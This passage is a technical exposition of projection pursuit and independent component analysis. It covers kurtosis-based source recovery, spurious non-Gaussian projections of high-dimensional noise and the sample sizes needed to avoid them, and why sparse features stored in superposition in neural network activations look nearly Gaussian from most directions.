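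To find several directions one at a time, the algorithm subtracts from u, after every round, its components along the directions already found. This is called deflation. A symmetric version updates all the directions together and then makes them perpendicular, treating them all alike. Virta and colleagues found that both versions separated the non-Gaussian part of the data from the Gaussian part equally well, but the symmetric version was generally better at recovering individual sources. With deflation, an error in the first direction affects all later ones.

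Some methods avoid the search. *Fourth Moments and Independent Component Analysis* (Miettinen, Taskinen and colleagues, 2014) compares FastICA with two such methods, FOBI and JADE, which use matrices of fourth moments. FOBI computes the eigenvectors of E[|z|²zzᵀ]. If the data is a rotated set of independent sources with variance 1, the eigenvalue for source i is κᵢ + d + 2, where κᵢ is its excess kurtosis. FOBI therefore cannot separate two sources with the same kurtosis. JADE uses many such matrices together and does not have this limitation. In most of the cases compared, JADE and symmetric FastICA gave the most accurate results.

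### Recovering independent sources

The search is sure to find something meaningful only if the data has a suitable structure. Suppose that z = Rs, where the sources s₁, …, s_d are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and R is a rotation. Whitening produces data of this form, up to a possible reflection, from any invertible linear mixture of d independent sources. The projection onto u is then

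u·z = a₁s₁ + … + a_d s_d,

where a = Rᵀu also has length 1. The number aᵢ is the weight of source i in the projection.

Because cumulants add, and multiplying a variable by c multiplies its fourth cumulant by c⁴, the excess kurtosis of the projection is, as in the previous section,

K = Σaᵢ⁴κᵢ.

If a Laplace source has an excess kurtosis of 3 and a uniform source has −1.2, the projection at angle θ from the Laplace source has excess kurtosis K = 3cos⁴θ − 1.2sin⁴θ. K falls from 3 at 0 degrees to 0.45 at 45 degrees, passes through zero at about 51 degrees and reaches −1.2 at 90 degrees. |K| therefore peaks at both sources, but a search that maximised K would find only the Laplace source, because K is lowest at the uniform source. *In Search of Non-Gaussian Components of a High-Dimensional Distribution* warns more generally that projection pursuit with a single index may work poorly on data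 that mixes heavy-tailed and light-tailed components.

The same pattern holds in any dimension d. If every κᵢ is non-zero, the local maxima of |K| are exactly the 2d directions in which one weight is +1 or −1 and the others are zero.

**No mixture of sources is a local maximum.** Write bᵢ = aᵢ², so that the bᵢ add up to 1 and K = Σκᵢbᵢ². Take a direction in which at least two weights are non-zero, and let i and j be two of the sources present. Move a small amount t from bⱼ to bᵢ, which keeps the length of a equal to 1. K then changes by

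2t(κᵢbᵢ − κⱼbⱼ) + t²(κᵢ + κⱼ).

If κᵢbᵢ and κⱼbⱼ differ for some pair, the first term dominates when t is small. Its sign depends on the sign of t, so one of the two possible moves increases |K|.

In the remaining case, κᵢbᵢ equals the same number c for every source present. Then K = Σ(κᵢbᵢ)bᵢ = cΣbᵢ = c, which is not zero, and every source present has a kurtosis of the same sign as c. The first term of the change is zero and the second has the same sign as K, so |K| increases again.

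**Every source is a local maximum of |K|.** When all the weight is on source i, K = κᵢ. If a small total t of squared weight moves to other sources, source i's contribution becomes κᵢ(1 − t)², which is smaller in size by about 2t|κᵢ|. The other sources can contribute at most t² times the largest |κⱼ| among them. For small t, this gain is less than the loss, so |K| falls.

With unlimited data, an exact hill-climbing search therefore ends at a source from almost any starting point. The source with the largest absolute kurtosis gives the highest peak. To recover the others, the search has to keep the lower peaks too, or remove each source after finding it.

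With g(y) = y³, the FastICA update simplifies to u⁺ = E[z(u·z)³] − 3u, which replaces each weight aᵢ with κᵢaᵢ³ before rescaling. Suppose two sources have equal kurtosis and starting weights of 0.8 and 0.6. The ratio of the smaller weight to the larger starts at 0.75 and falls to 0.42, 0.075 and 0.0004 in successive rounds. This cubic convergence gives the algorithm its name. In high dimensions all the starting weights are small, so sampling error can hide their cubes. Ricci and colleagues show that FastICA may then need a very large sample.

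The recovery argument also extends to some other indices. *Notion of information and independent component analysis* (2020) identifies valid choices by two properties. Multiplying a variable by c must multiply the index by c², and the index of a sum of independent variables must not exceed the sum of their indices. If Q is such an index, then

Q(Σaᵢsᵢ) ≤ Σaᵢ²Q(sᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ Q(sᵢ),

so no mixture scores higher than the best source. The square root of |κ₄| and the two-thirds power of |κ₃| both qualify. This argument concerns only the highest score and, unlike the proof for kurtosis, does not rule out lower peaks at mixtures.

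Negentropy gives a reason to recover all the sources together. The mutual information of several variables measures their total dependence and is zero only when they are independent. Hyvärinen and Oja show that the mutual information of uncorrelated projections with variance 1 equals a constant minus the sum of their negentropies. Maximizing this sum therefore makes the projections as independent as possible, even if no exactly independent sources exist.

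### Comon's theorem and Gaussian sources

The proof for kurtosis does not apply to sources with zero excess kurtosis. A single such source can still be found, because it lies along the only direction perpendicular to all the others. But if two sources both have Marriott's 1:4:1 clusters, excess kurtosis is zero in every direction of the plane they span, so it cannot separate them. If the clusters are tight, the sixth cumulant can separate them, because it is −6 along each source and −1.5 halfway between them.

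Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, gave conditions under which the data determine the sources, whichever index is used. Suppose the data are x = As, where A is an invertible d × d matrix and the entries of s are d independent sources, at most one of them Gaussian. If a matrix B makes the entries of Bx independent, then each entry is a source multiplied by a non-zero constant, and each source appears exactly once.

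*A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation* notes that Comon's proof uses the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. By this theorem, if two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that appears in both sums must be Gaussian. For whitened data, let a·s and b·s be two of the recovered projections, where a and b are perpendicular. Since at most one source is Gaussian, the two projections can share at most one source. If they shared exactly one, a·b = Σaᵢbᵢ would have a single non-zero term and could not be zero, so they share none. Since there are d projections and d sources, each projection must contain exactly one source.

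ICA cannot determine the order, sign or scale of the sources. Doubling a source and halving the corresponding column of A gives the same data, as does reversing the signs of both or reordering the sources and columns together. By convention, ICA fixes the scale by setting each source's variance to 1, which still leaves the sign free. Hyvärinen and Oja consider the sign insignificant in most applications.

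Two Gaussian sources cause a more serious ambiguity. If s₁ and s₂ are independent standard Gaussian variables, their joint density is

exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2)/(2π).

This depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the plane does not change it. For any angle θ, consider the new variables

y₁ = s₁cos θ + s₂sin θ and y₂ = −s₁sin θ + s₂cos θ.

Both combinations have variance 1, and their covariance is −cos θ sin θ + sin θ cos θ = 0. They are jointly Gaussian, so zero covariance makes them independent. Every angle θ therefore gives a pair of independent sources that fits the data equally well, so no index or amount of data can identify the original pair.

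If k of the d sources are Gaussian, the non-Gaussian ones can still be recovered, but k(k − 1)/2 angles within the Gaussian part cannot be determined. Virta and colleagues treat that part as noise and try to recover only the non-Gaussian sources.

Comon's theorem does not guarantee that a real data set consists of independent sources. Hyvärinen and Oja point out that if the data set does not, the algorithm still returns directions, but they are only the directions of projection pursuit. They describe an experiment in which Vigário and colleagues could check the results against causes they had created themselves. The researchers recorded the magnetic field around a person's head with 122 sensors. They asked the person to blink, move their eyes from side to side and clench their teeth, and they placed a digital watch a metre from the helmet. FastICA returned separate components for the blinks,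 the eye movements and the heartbeat, and two for the biting, apparently from different sets of muscles. The watch appeared in its own component after the researchers filtered out slow changes in the signals.

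## Non-Gaussian projections in pure noise

The proofs that a search ends at a real source assume unlimited data. In a finite sample, some directions look non-Gaussian by chance, and a search for high scores tends to find them. J. B. Copas warned of this in the published discussion of Jones and Sibson's 1987 paper. He feared that ever more extensive computer searches would "outstrip our ability to interpret the results". He compared the problem with regression, where picking the best few predictors from a long list can grossly exaggerate their effects. He guessed that n would have to be extremely large when d is large. Jones and Sibson cited N. E. Day, who showed in 1969 that projections of simulated Gaussian data can contain apparent clusters.

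The Diaconis–Freedman theorem does not prevent false discoveries, because it covers only most directions and searching can find the exceptions. To rule out false discoveries, we need every direction to look Gaussian, which takes far more data. For n independent draws from a d-dimensional standard Gaussian, Diaconis and Freedman also showed that even the least Gaussian projection approaches a Gaussian if n/d grows without limit, but not if n/d approaches a finite constant.

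### Aiming at a single point

The simplest way to find a non-Gaussian direction in noise is to choose the direction of one of the data points. In the same 1987 discussion, Iain Johnstone of Stanford observed that "each point is an outlier in its own projection".

Let x₁, …, xₙ be whitened Gaussian noise, and let u = x₁/|x₁|. The first point projects to |x₁|, which is about √d. The other n − 1 points are independent of u, so their projections are ordinary standard Gaussian values with an average fourth power of 3. The average over all n points is therefore about

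(d² + 3(n − 1))/n ≈ 3 + d²/n.

If n is much larger than d, the variance stays close to 1, and the excess kurtosis is about d²/n. The table gives the excess kurtosis at d = 1,000, beside its standard error, √(24/n), for a direction chosen without looking at the data.

| Number of points n | Excess kurtosis when aimed at one point | Standard error for a direction fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 82 | 0.05 |
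| 100,000 | 9.8 | 0.015 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 0.005 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |

At n = 100,000, the histogram is a bell curve of 99,999 values plus one outlier 32 standard deviations from the mean. Its excess kurtosis is still more than three times that of a Laplace distribution. The log-cosh index barely changes because the outlier adds only about 0.0003 to the average, well below the sampling error of 0.0014.

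Johnstone reported that when Jerome Friedman maximised a moment index on simulated Gaussian data, the best view was repeatedly a Gaussian cluster with a single distant outlier. Removing the points farthest from the mean did not help. In ten dimensions, even after the farthest tenth of the points are removed, the farthest remaining point is still about four standard deviations from the mean when the data are projected onto its direction. Friedman called such points "pseudo-outliers" and found that in higher dimensions they seriously distracted the search from other structure.

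A search can find at least as much excess kurtosis as aiming at one data point does, so the highest excess kurtosis in noise is at least about d²/n. In *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit*, Grozavescu and Girolami (2026) prove that, for data without heavy tails, the measured excess kurtosis differs from its true value by at most √(d/n) + d²/n in every direction at once, up to constants and logarithmic factors. Kurtosis measured after a search is therefore reliable only if n is far larger than d².

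### The shapes that noise can take

One outlier can change the kurtosis, but changing the whole histogram requires control over many points. The number of points we can control depends on d/n.

If d is larger than n, we can choose the projected values. The n equations u·xⱼ = tⱼ have a solution for any targets t₁, …, tₙ, but u must also have length 1. For Gaussian noise, the shortest solution has a squared length of about Σtⱼ²/(d − n). This is at most 1 if the average of tⱼ² is at most d/n − 1, and we can make up any missing length by adding a vector perpendicular to all the data points. With 100 points in 1,000 dimensions, the limit on the average is 9. Some direction therefore places half of the points at almost exactly +3 and the other half at almost exactly −3, and we can choose beforehand which points go in each half.

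Whitening the sample does not prevent this. If n = d + 1, whitening turns any data set in general position into the corners of a regular simplex, so clustered data can no longer be distinguished from pure noise.

*Projection pursuit in high dimensions* (Bickel, Kur and Nadler, 2018) works out which histograms Gaussian noise can produce as n and d grow together. *Overparametrized linear dimensionality reductions* (Montanari and Zhou, 2022) restates the bounds. The next table gives them in terms of d/n.

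| Limit of d/n | Histograms that some direction in noise can show |
|---|---|
| Infinity | Any distribution |
| A constant of at least 1 | Every distribution with mean square up to d/n − 1, and none with mean square above (1 + √(d/n))² |
| A constant between 0 and 1 | Some non-Gaussian distributions, all with cumulative distributions within a constant times √((d/n)·log(n/d)) of the Gaussian one |
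| 0 | Only the Gaussian |

The last row is consistent with the kurtosis calculation. At d = 1,000 and n = 100,000, d/n is 0.01, and the cumulative distribution along every direction is fairly close to Gaussian. A single outlier changes this distribution by only 1/n, however far out it lies.

When n exceeds d, we can no longer choose every point's projected value, but we can still choose nearly d of them. With 10,000 points in 1,000 dimensions, some direction is perpendicular to any 999 points we pick. Those points all project to exactly zero, and the other 9,001 follow a Gaussian. The histogram has a spike at zero containing a tenth of the data, and its excess kurtosis is about 0.33, nearly seven standard errors above zero. Montanari and Zhou prove that, in the limit, at most a fraction d/n of the points can lie in such spikes, so an exact two-point split is impossible once n is larger than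 d.

Smooth shapes are easier to find in noise. Montanari and Zhou give a formula for how many points per dimension Gaussian noise can have and still contain a projection with a given shape. For a uniform distribution with variance 1, the formula guarantees such a projection when n is below about 2.1d, so 2,000 Gaussian points in 1,000 dimensions have a direction along which the histogram is nearly flat. For smooth shapes in general, the limit is roughly n = d/J, where J is the shape's negentropy, apart from constants and a logarithmic factor. Shapes closer to Gaussian have lower negentropy, so we need more data to rule out chance.

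Restricting the search to sparse directions, which involve only a few of the d variables, removes the problem. Bickel and colleagues proved that all such projections of noise become Gaussian even when d/n approaches a positive constant. Roughly, this is because the largest of N Gaussian errors is only about √(2 log N) standard errors. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten variables from 1,000, which makes the largest error about ten standard errors, and the search within each set is only ten-dimensional. However, sparsity depends on the axes, because a direction that involves three of the original measurements may involve all the coordinates after a rotation. The restriction therefore helps only if there is a reason to expect structure along a few particular variables.

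### The largest distance from a Gaussian

Montanari and Zhou also found exactly how far from a standard Gaussian any projection of noise can be, measured by the 2-Wasserstein distance. To compute this distance between two histograms with equally many values, we sort both lists, pair the values in order, and take the root mean square of the differences. As n and d grow in proportion, the largest distance over all directions approaches

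√(d/n).

This is 0.32 at ten points per dimension and 0.1 at a hundred.

The extreme case in the proof is the first principal component of the noise, along which the values follow a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 + √(d/n). Sampling error alone makes the cloud look stretched in that direction, and whitening the sample would remove the stretch. Projecting toward a single data point gives almost the same distance by producing an outlier, since moving one value by √d adds d/n to the mean squared displacement. At d = 1,000 and n = 100,000, the outlier gives a distance of about 0.086, compared with the limit of 0.1. A large Wasserstein distance can therefore come from a wider bell curve, one distant point or a genuine change of shape.

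### The directions that an algorithm can reach

Noise may contain a non-Gaussian projection that no practical search would find. In *Algorithmic Threshold for High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit I*, Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026) study which histograms an algorithm can produce by choosing a projection of Gaussian noise. They consider Lipschitz algorithms, for which the chosen direction changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the data, and the multiple does not grow with d. Many gradient-based searches are in this class.

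Their answer describes a particle that starts at zero and moves at random for one unit of time. The histogram is the distribution of its final position. Without control, the particle follows Brownian motion and its final position is standard Gaussian. A controller can change the particle's volatility σ, which is normally 1, in response to its path so far. In the simplest version, which ignores the signs of the projected values, the only limit is that the average of (σ − 1)² over all paths must be at most d/n at every moment. A Lipschitz algorithm can reach a histogram in noise exactly when some controller can produce it, or come arbitrarily close, within this limit. When signs matter, the controller may also push the particle left or right, and the pushes count toward the same limit.

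Keeping σ at 1 + √(d/n) throughout gives the wide Gaussian that Montanari and Zhou found to be the extreme case. Raising σ when the particle is far from zero and lowering it when the particle is near zero gives heavy tails. With a hundred points per dimension, σ can differ from 1 by at most 0.1 in root mean square, so every reachable histogram is close to Gaussian.

Huang and colleagues propose that a projection suggests real structure only if its histogram lies outside this set. A histogram inside the set is weak evidence, because an algorithm could have found one like it in pure noise. Even if noise contains some histograms outside the set, no Lipschitz algorithm would have found them there.

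This is a more exact standard than a distance from the Gaussian, but it has practical limits. The theorem applies in the limit of large n and d and gives no margin of error for a particular data set. A search outside the Lipschitz class might find more histograms in pure noise. A single outlier can dominate the kurtosis without changing the limiting histogram, because its share of the data vanishes as n grows. A histogram outside the set shows only that the data is not Gaussian noise, and the reason may just be that the points differ greatly in length.

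### Finding a real signal

If the data does contain a non-Gaussian direction, a search must distinguish it from directions that look non-Gaussian only because of noise. Mukherjee, Mukherjee and Ghoshdastidar (2023), in *Wasserstein Projection Pursuit of Non-Gaussian Signals*, prove that this is possible in a model where a small subspace holds the non-Gaussian part of the data, and the remaining directions are nearly Gaussian and independent of it. If n is a large enough multiple of d (they do not compute how large), the measured Wasserstein distance from a Gaussian is close to the true distance along all directions at once. Directions that maximise the measured distance, each perpendicular to those before it, then lie mostly within the non-Gaussian subspace. The guarantee is strongest when all directions in that subspace are about equally far from Gaussian.

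Montanari and Zhou's limit shows roughly how much data this takes. A two-point split is 0.64 away from a Gaussian of the same variance, which exceeds √(d/n) once n is above about 2.5d. A uniform distribution is much closer, at 0.21, and exceeds the limit only once n is above about 22d.

However, Mukherjee and colleagues give no efficient way to find the maximum. The Wasserstein distance can have many local peaks, and the time needed to check a fine grid of directions grows exponentially with d. Ricci and colleagues compare the sample sizes that practical algorithms need on a simple test case, where the data is Gaussian in all directions but one. Along that direction, each point has a random shift of +1 or −1, in suitable units, plus Gaussian noise. The data is whitened, so PCA cannot find this direction.

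| Method | Order of n required | Value at d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | d | 10³ |
| Best efficient methods | d² | 10⁶ |
| Stochastic gradient descent, one new point per step | d³ | 10⁹ |
| FastICA from a random start | d⁴ | 10¹² |

These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors. FastICA needs so many points because its starting weight on the hidden direction is only about 1/√d. The kurtosis update cubes this weight, giving a signal of order d^(−3/2). Sampling adds an error of about 1/√n in each of the d coordinates, for a total length of about √(d/n). The signal is larger than the error only if d^(−3/2) > √(d/n), or n > d⁴.

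The simulations by Ricci and colleagues are consistent with this. With n = d², the weight on the hidden direction stayed near 1/√d. With n = d^3.2 it rose slowly and erratically, and with n = d⁴ FastICA found the direction within a few steps. The pattern was the same whether they reused the same data at every step or used new data each time.

Stochastic gradient descent also starts with a tiny weight, but it moves in small steps and accumulates the signal over many points. Ricci and colleagues reduced the number of points it needs to about d² by averaging the index over directions far from the current one, which makes the slope near a random start easier to detect. This works with excess kurtosis, but the two standard FastICA contrasts, including log cosh, still need about d³ points. In general, choosing the right index requires knowledge of the hidden distribution. Arnab Auddy and Ming Yuan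 instead devised a starting direction that lets FastICA succeed with about d² points.

Non-Gaussian directions can be easier to find in real data. On small patches of photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, FastICA made no progress with n = 2d but found a non-Gaussian direction with n = 2d². Ricci and colleagues attribute this success partly to the strong non-Gaussianity of photographs. The usual contrast functions are symmetric, so skewness does not explain it. When they built artificial data with skewness but no excess kurtosis, FastICA did not find a non-Gaussian direction.

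Between about d and d² points, the data in this test case contains enough information to detect the hidden direction, but no known efficient algorithm finds it. Researchers call this a statistical-to-computational gap. Lower bounds for broad classes of algorithms support the existence of this gap, but they don't cover every possible algorithm. A failed search in this range is therefore poor evidence that the data has no structure. Projecting the data onto the direction of a single noise point also gives an excess kurtosis above 1 in this range, so a search by kurtosis can both miss a real direction and return a false one.

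### Searching a smaller space

One remedy is to search fewer dimensions. Grozavescu and Girolami study data in which a few hidden quantities are measured through a known linear process with added Gaussian noise. Once the data are rescaled so that the noise has variance 1 in every direction, the signal lies in a known subspace, and all directions perpendicular to it contain only noise. They look for the direction with the lowest excess kurtosis, which suits a signal made of two equal clusters.

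A search of the whole space for the lowest excess kurtosis can select a direction that contains only noise. If n is even and the noise has at least n − 1 dimensions, some pure-noise direction has a measured excess kurtosis of exactly −2, the lowest possible value. Restricting the search to the signal subspace excludes these directions but keeps the true minimum, because adding independent Gaussian noise to a projection only brings its excess kurtosis closer to zero. This holds only if some signal direction has negative excess kurtosis. If every signal direction has positive excess kurtosis, the true minimum is zero and lies in the pure-noise directions.

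The sample size that guarantees recovery is proportional to the dimension of the space searched, divided by the square of the signal's excess kurtosis, apart from logarithmic factors and constants. If the subspace is unknown, one can first estimate it with PCA. Grozavescu and Girolami compare this estimate with a kurtosis search inside the true subspace, and measure the weakest signal strength at which each succeeds. When the signal is weak, its contribution to the variance grows with the square of its strength, but its kurtosis grows with the fourth power. Their bounds therefore suggest thresholds proportional to (d/n)^(1/4) for PCA and (s/n)^(1/8) for the kurtosis search, where s is the dimension of the subspace. For fixed s, the ratio of the kurtosis threshold to the PCA threshold should grow like

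(n/d²)^(1/8).

In simulations covering five orders of magnitude in n/d², the measured exponent was 0.156, and its 95% interval of 0.118 to 0.174 includes the predicted 0.125. With 4,096 points in 1,024 dimensions, the kurtosis search needed a signal strength of 0.92 to succeed, while PCA needed 2.20. With 262,144 points in 32 dimensions, the kurtosis search needed 0.49 and PCA 0.22. Knowing the subspace is thus most valuable when n is small compared with d².

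The law is less reliable in other respects. When the dimension of the subspace varied, the kurtosis threshold grew with an exponent of 0.325 instead of 0.125. The value of n/d² at which the two methods perform equally well changed by a factor of four depending on the required accuracy, and by a factor of about a hundred when the clusters lay along the direction of largest variance. The kurtosis search also used the true subspace, which is possible only when someone knows how the measurements arose.

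### Checking a discovery

Held-out data offers the most direct check. We choose the direction using one part of the data and compute the histogram of the projection on another part. We should also fix the centring and whitening on the first part. The chosen direction is then independent of the new points, so ordinary standard errors apply. The direction aimed at a single noise point has an excess kurtosis of 9.8 in the original sample of 100,000, but on 10,000 new points it should be within about 0.1 of zero.

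The two parts must be independent. If neighbouring patches of one photograph fall on both sides of the split, a direction that fits only that photograph will appear to succeed on the held-out part. The held-out part must also be large enough to include rare events. If a real direction stands out in only one point in 10,000, a held-out set of 10,000 points has a 37% chance of containing no example.

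Held-out data can show that a direction is false, but the search still has to find the true one. Grozavescu and Girolami showed this by adding coordinates of pure noise to their simulated data. The unrestricted search chose directions whose excess kurtosis was close to zero on new data. With 12,800 held-out points, the true direction scored better than the chosen one, but the search had never found it. With only 800, the false direction could score better by chance, even on the held-out points. Doubling the amount of data improved the restricted search but hardly changed the result of the unrestricted one.

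The other check is to run the same search on noise. Jones and Sibson pointed out that a Gaussian cloud with the same n and d is an obvious standard of comparison for projection pursuit. We generate such a cloud, whiten it the same way, search it with the same index and number of starts, and record the highest score. If the real data were also Gaussian noise, it would have a 1% chance of scoring higher than all of 99 simulated clouds. Unlike the general theorems, these simulations also account for the weaknesses of the particular algorithm.

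The lower peaks are harder to interpret because the second-highest peak in the data has no natural counterpart in the noise. Friedman compared every peak with the highest peak from each simulation, which Jones and Sibson called an obvious conservative approach. The comparison cloud also needs to match the data in the respects that don't interest us. If the data points vary in length, we can give the cloud's points the same lengths but random directions, as Lyu and Simoncelli did, so that a high score doesn't merely reflect unequal lengths.

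Comparing a direction with matched noise and testing it on held-out data can give different results. Suppose a data set of 100,000 points in 1,000 dimensions is Gaussian except for one Laplace direction, which has an excess kurtosis of 3. Searches of matched noise can find directions with an excess kurtosis near 10, so the Laplace direction would fail the noise comparison. On held-out data, however, its excess kurtosis would stay near 3, while that of the false directions would fall to about zero. A search can therefore still identify the Laplace direction if it saves many candidates, including those with lower kurtosis than the directions found in noise.

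## Why sparse features in superposition look Gaussian from most directions

Independent component analysis assumes at most d hidden sources in d dimensions, but neural networks may store many more. If they do, projecting onto a random direction mixes so many sources that the histogram of the projections is close to Gaussian, and even the projections onto a source's own direction may be only slightly non-Gaussian.

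### Activations, features and superposition

A neural network transforms its input in a series of layers, and the numbers each layer computes are called its activations. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of d activations for each token at each layer. A text of n tokens therefore gives a cloud of n points in d dimensions at each layer.

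Researchers want to know which properties of the input, called features, these points encode. A feature might be that the text is in French or that it mentions a dog. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) generally treats each feature as having its own direction. When the feature is active, the network adds a vector in that direction to the activations. In vectors that represent words, for example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen". A feature can be a complicated function of the input, since only the step from feature values to activations has to be linear.

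According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more features than they have dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. When d is large, a d-dimensional space has room for far more than d such directions. Because they are not exactly perpendicular, projecting onto one feature's direction also picks up a little of every other active feature. This interference is small if features are sparse, meaning that each is active on only a small share of inputs.

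Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks that compressed the values of many features into fewer dimensions and then reconstructed them. With 20 features and five dimensions, a purely linear network kept only the five most important features. Adding a ReLU, which replaces negative outputs with zero, made no difference when the features were always active. As the features became rarer, the network with the ReLU stored more than five in overlapping directions. It first placed some features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

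The ReLU helps because it can remove small amounts of interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives the example of two features stored in one dimension. As the features become sparser, a decoder with a ReLU recovers almost all the variance of both, whereas every linear decoder misses at least half the variance of each.

Superposition is harder to establish in trained networks because nobody knows their true features. Researchers proposed it to explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated features, but Shi and colleagues point out that this also happens when perpendicular feature directions are rotated away from the neuron axes. Some networks may have little superposition. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues estimated the number of features that networks effectively use. They found no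 more than one per neuron in small networks trained on algorithmic tasks, and suspect this is because the inputs were not sparse enough. Some features may also not fit the hypothesis. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) reports that recent work has found interpretable features with more complicated geometry than a single direction.

### A model with many sparse features

A simple model shows what superposition does to histograms. Let w₁, …, w_m be m random directions in d dimensions, and let each activation vector be

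x = s₁w₁ + … + s_m w_m.

The coefficients sᵢ are independent. Each equals +1 with probability p/2, −1 with probability p/2, and 0 otherwise, so mp features are active at once on average.

Each coefficient's variance and fourth moment are both p, so its fourth cumulant is p − 3p² and its excess kurtosis is (1 − 3p)/p. At p = 0.002 the excess kurtosis is 497, so a single feature without interference is extremely non-Gaussian.

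The projection onto a direction u gives feature i the weight aᵢ = u·wᵢ. Since cumulants of independent variables add, the projection's excess kurtosis is

K(u) = [(1 − 3p)/p] · Σaᵢ⁴/(Σaᵢ²)².

The second factor measures how unevenly the projection's weight is spread across the features. It equals 1 if a single feature has all the weight, and 1/m if all m weights have the same size.

**Along a random direction**, each aᵢ² averages 1/d and each aᵢ⁴ averages about 3/d². The two sums are therefore about m/d and 3m/d², the second factor is about 3/m, and

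K(random) ≈ 3(1 − 3p)/(mp).

For sparse features, this is roughly 3 divided by the average number of features active at once, or about 0.03 with 100 active features. The dimension d cancels out.

We can also derive this result from the lengths of the points. For white data, the average excess kurtosis over directions is about three times the relative variance of the squared length. Here the squared length is roughly the number of active features, which follows an approximate Poisson distribution with mean mp, so its relative variance is 1/(mp). The excess kurtosis along a random direction therefore reflects variation in how many features are active and reveals almost nothing about which ones. If the same number were active every time, the excess kurtosis would be nearly zero, even if that number were one.

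**Along a feature's own direction**, say w₁, the first feature has weight 1 and each of the others has a weight of about 1/√d in size. The sum of squares is then about 1 + m/d and the sum of fourth powers about 1 + 3m/d², which gives

K(own) ≈ (1 − 3p)(1 + 3m/d²)/(p(1 + m/d)²).

The table evaluates both formulas at d = 1,000.

| Features m | Probability p | Active at once, mp | Excess kurtosis, random direction | Excess kurtosis, own direction | Ratio |
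|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 20 | 0.14 | 12 | 84 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 20 | 0.15 | 4.2 | 28 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 100 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 4.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 1.3 |

With 10,000 features, the interference along w₁ has variance mp/d = 0.02, so its standard deviation is 0.14. When the feature is active, the projection is around +1 or −1, seven standard deviations from the centre. The feature is active for only one point in 500, but those points form two separate bumps.

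With 100,000 features, the interference has a standard deviation of 0.32, so an active feature moves the projection by only 3.2 standard deviations. The feature is active for one point in 1,000, but interference alone moves 1.6 points in 1,000 at least that far, so the bumps disappear into the tails of the bell curve.

A search also has to distinguish these values from ones that arise by chance. With n samples in d dimensions, the projection onto a direction pointing at a single noise sample has an excess kurtosis of about d²/n. At d = 1,000, this falls below 4.2 once n exceeds about 240,000, but it stays above 0.13 until n reaches about 8 million.

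### The limit at d² features

When m is well above d, the ratio of the two formulas simplifies to

K(own)/K(random) ≈ 1 + d²/(3m).

The probability p cancels out, so making all the features sparser raises both values without improving the contrast between them. Along w₁, the first feature contributes 1 to the sum of fourth powers, and each of the others contributes about 3/d². The others together contribute as much as the first when m = d²/3, or about 333,000 features at d = 1,000. As m passes d², a feature's own direction has almost the same excess kurtosis as any other direction.

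This limit applies to kurtosis, but the data may still contain clear evidence of the features. Suppose m is a million, d is 1,000 and p is 0.00001, so that ten features are active at once. Excess kurtosis is 0.3 along a random direction and 0.4 along a feature's own direction. But when that feature is active, it produces a value ten standard deviations from the centre, and interference from other features almost never produces a value that extreme. A histogram of ten million points along that direction would show about 100 isolated values.

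Higher powers give such values more weight. Replacing the fourth cumulant with the sixth makes the ratio approximately 1 + d³/(15m), or about 68 in this example. But estimates of sixth powers need much more data and are even more sensitive to outliers.

*Identifiable but Hard to Estimate* (Xiao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in two dimensions, with ten independent sources whose directions are spaced evenly around a half-circle, 18 degrees apart. With the source distribution used in the paper, the excess kurtosis is exactly 0.6 along every direction. Every projection is therefore visibly non-Gaussian, but fourth moments don't reveal where the sources lie. The lowest-order cumulants that do reveal this are of order 20. Even if everything except the overall rotation were known, estimating it to within 4.5 degrees with 75% reliability would take at least 60 million observations.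 The number required grows exponentially with the number of sources.

### Whether the peaks lie at the features

A feature's own direction may score higher than a random one without being a peak of the index. A search climbs to peaks, so it would then stop somewhere else. On white data, maximising the excess kurtosis in this model (with p below 1/3) means maximising

F(u) = Σ(u·wᵢ)⁴.

If the feature directions are perpendicular, the peaks lie exactly on them. *Landscape analysis of an improved power method for tensor decomposition* (Kileel, Klock and Pereira, 2021) shows what can happen otherwise with an example of two directions in a plane. If the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, the peaks move toward each other. At 70 degrees each peak is about three degrees away from the true direction, and at 60 degrees the two merge into a single peak halfway between. Whitening would fix this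 by making the two directions perpendicular, but it cannot make more than d directions perpendicular in d dimensions.

Random directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other, but there are many of them. Mathematicians study the problem of recovering the directions wᵢ as the decomposition of a fourth-order tensor, which here is a d × d × d × d table of the activations' fourth cumulants.

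The average of F over all directions is about 3m/d². *On the Optimization Landscape of Tensor Decompositions* (Ge and Ma, 2017) proves that when the feature directions are random and m is well above d and well below d², F has exactly 2m peaks among the directions where it exceeds this average by any fixed percentage. There is one peak near each wᵢ and one near each −wᵢ. The distance from a peak to its feature direction is of order √(m/d³), up to logarithmic factors. For 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, √(m/d³) is 0.01, or about half a degree.

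Ge and Ma's theorem doesn't settle whether false peaks exist at lower values of F, where a search from a random direction usually starts. They conjecture that a few steps uphill are enough to reach the region the theorem covers. In *Analysis of the Optimization Landscapes for Overcomplete Representation Learning*, Qu, Zhai and colleagues (2019) point out that this region's share of the sphere shrinks geometrically as d grows.

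Qu and colleagues prove that there are no false peaks anywhere, but under much stricter conditions. The directions must be evenly arranged, so that the data is already white, and their overlaps must be very small. The limit on m approaches 3d only as the overlaps approach zero. With its stated constants, the theorem covers no set of more than d directions at d = 1,000.

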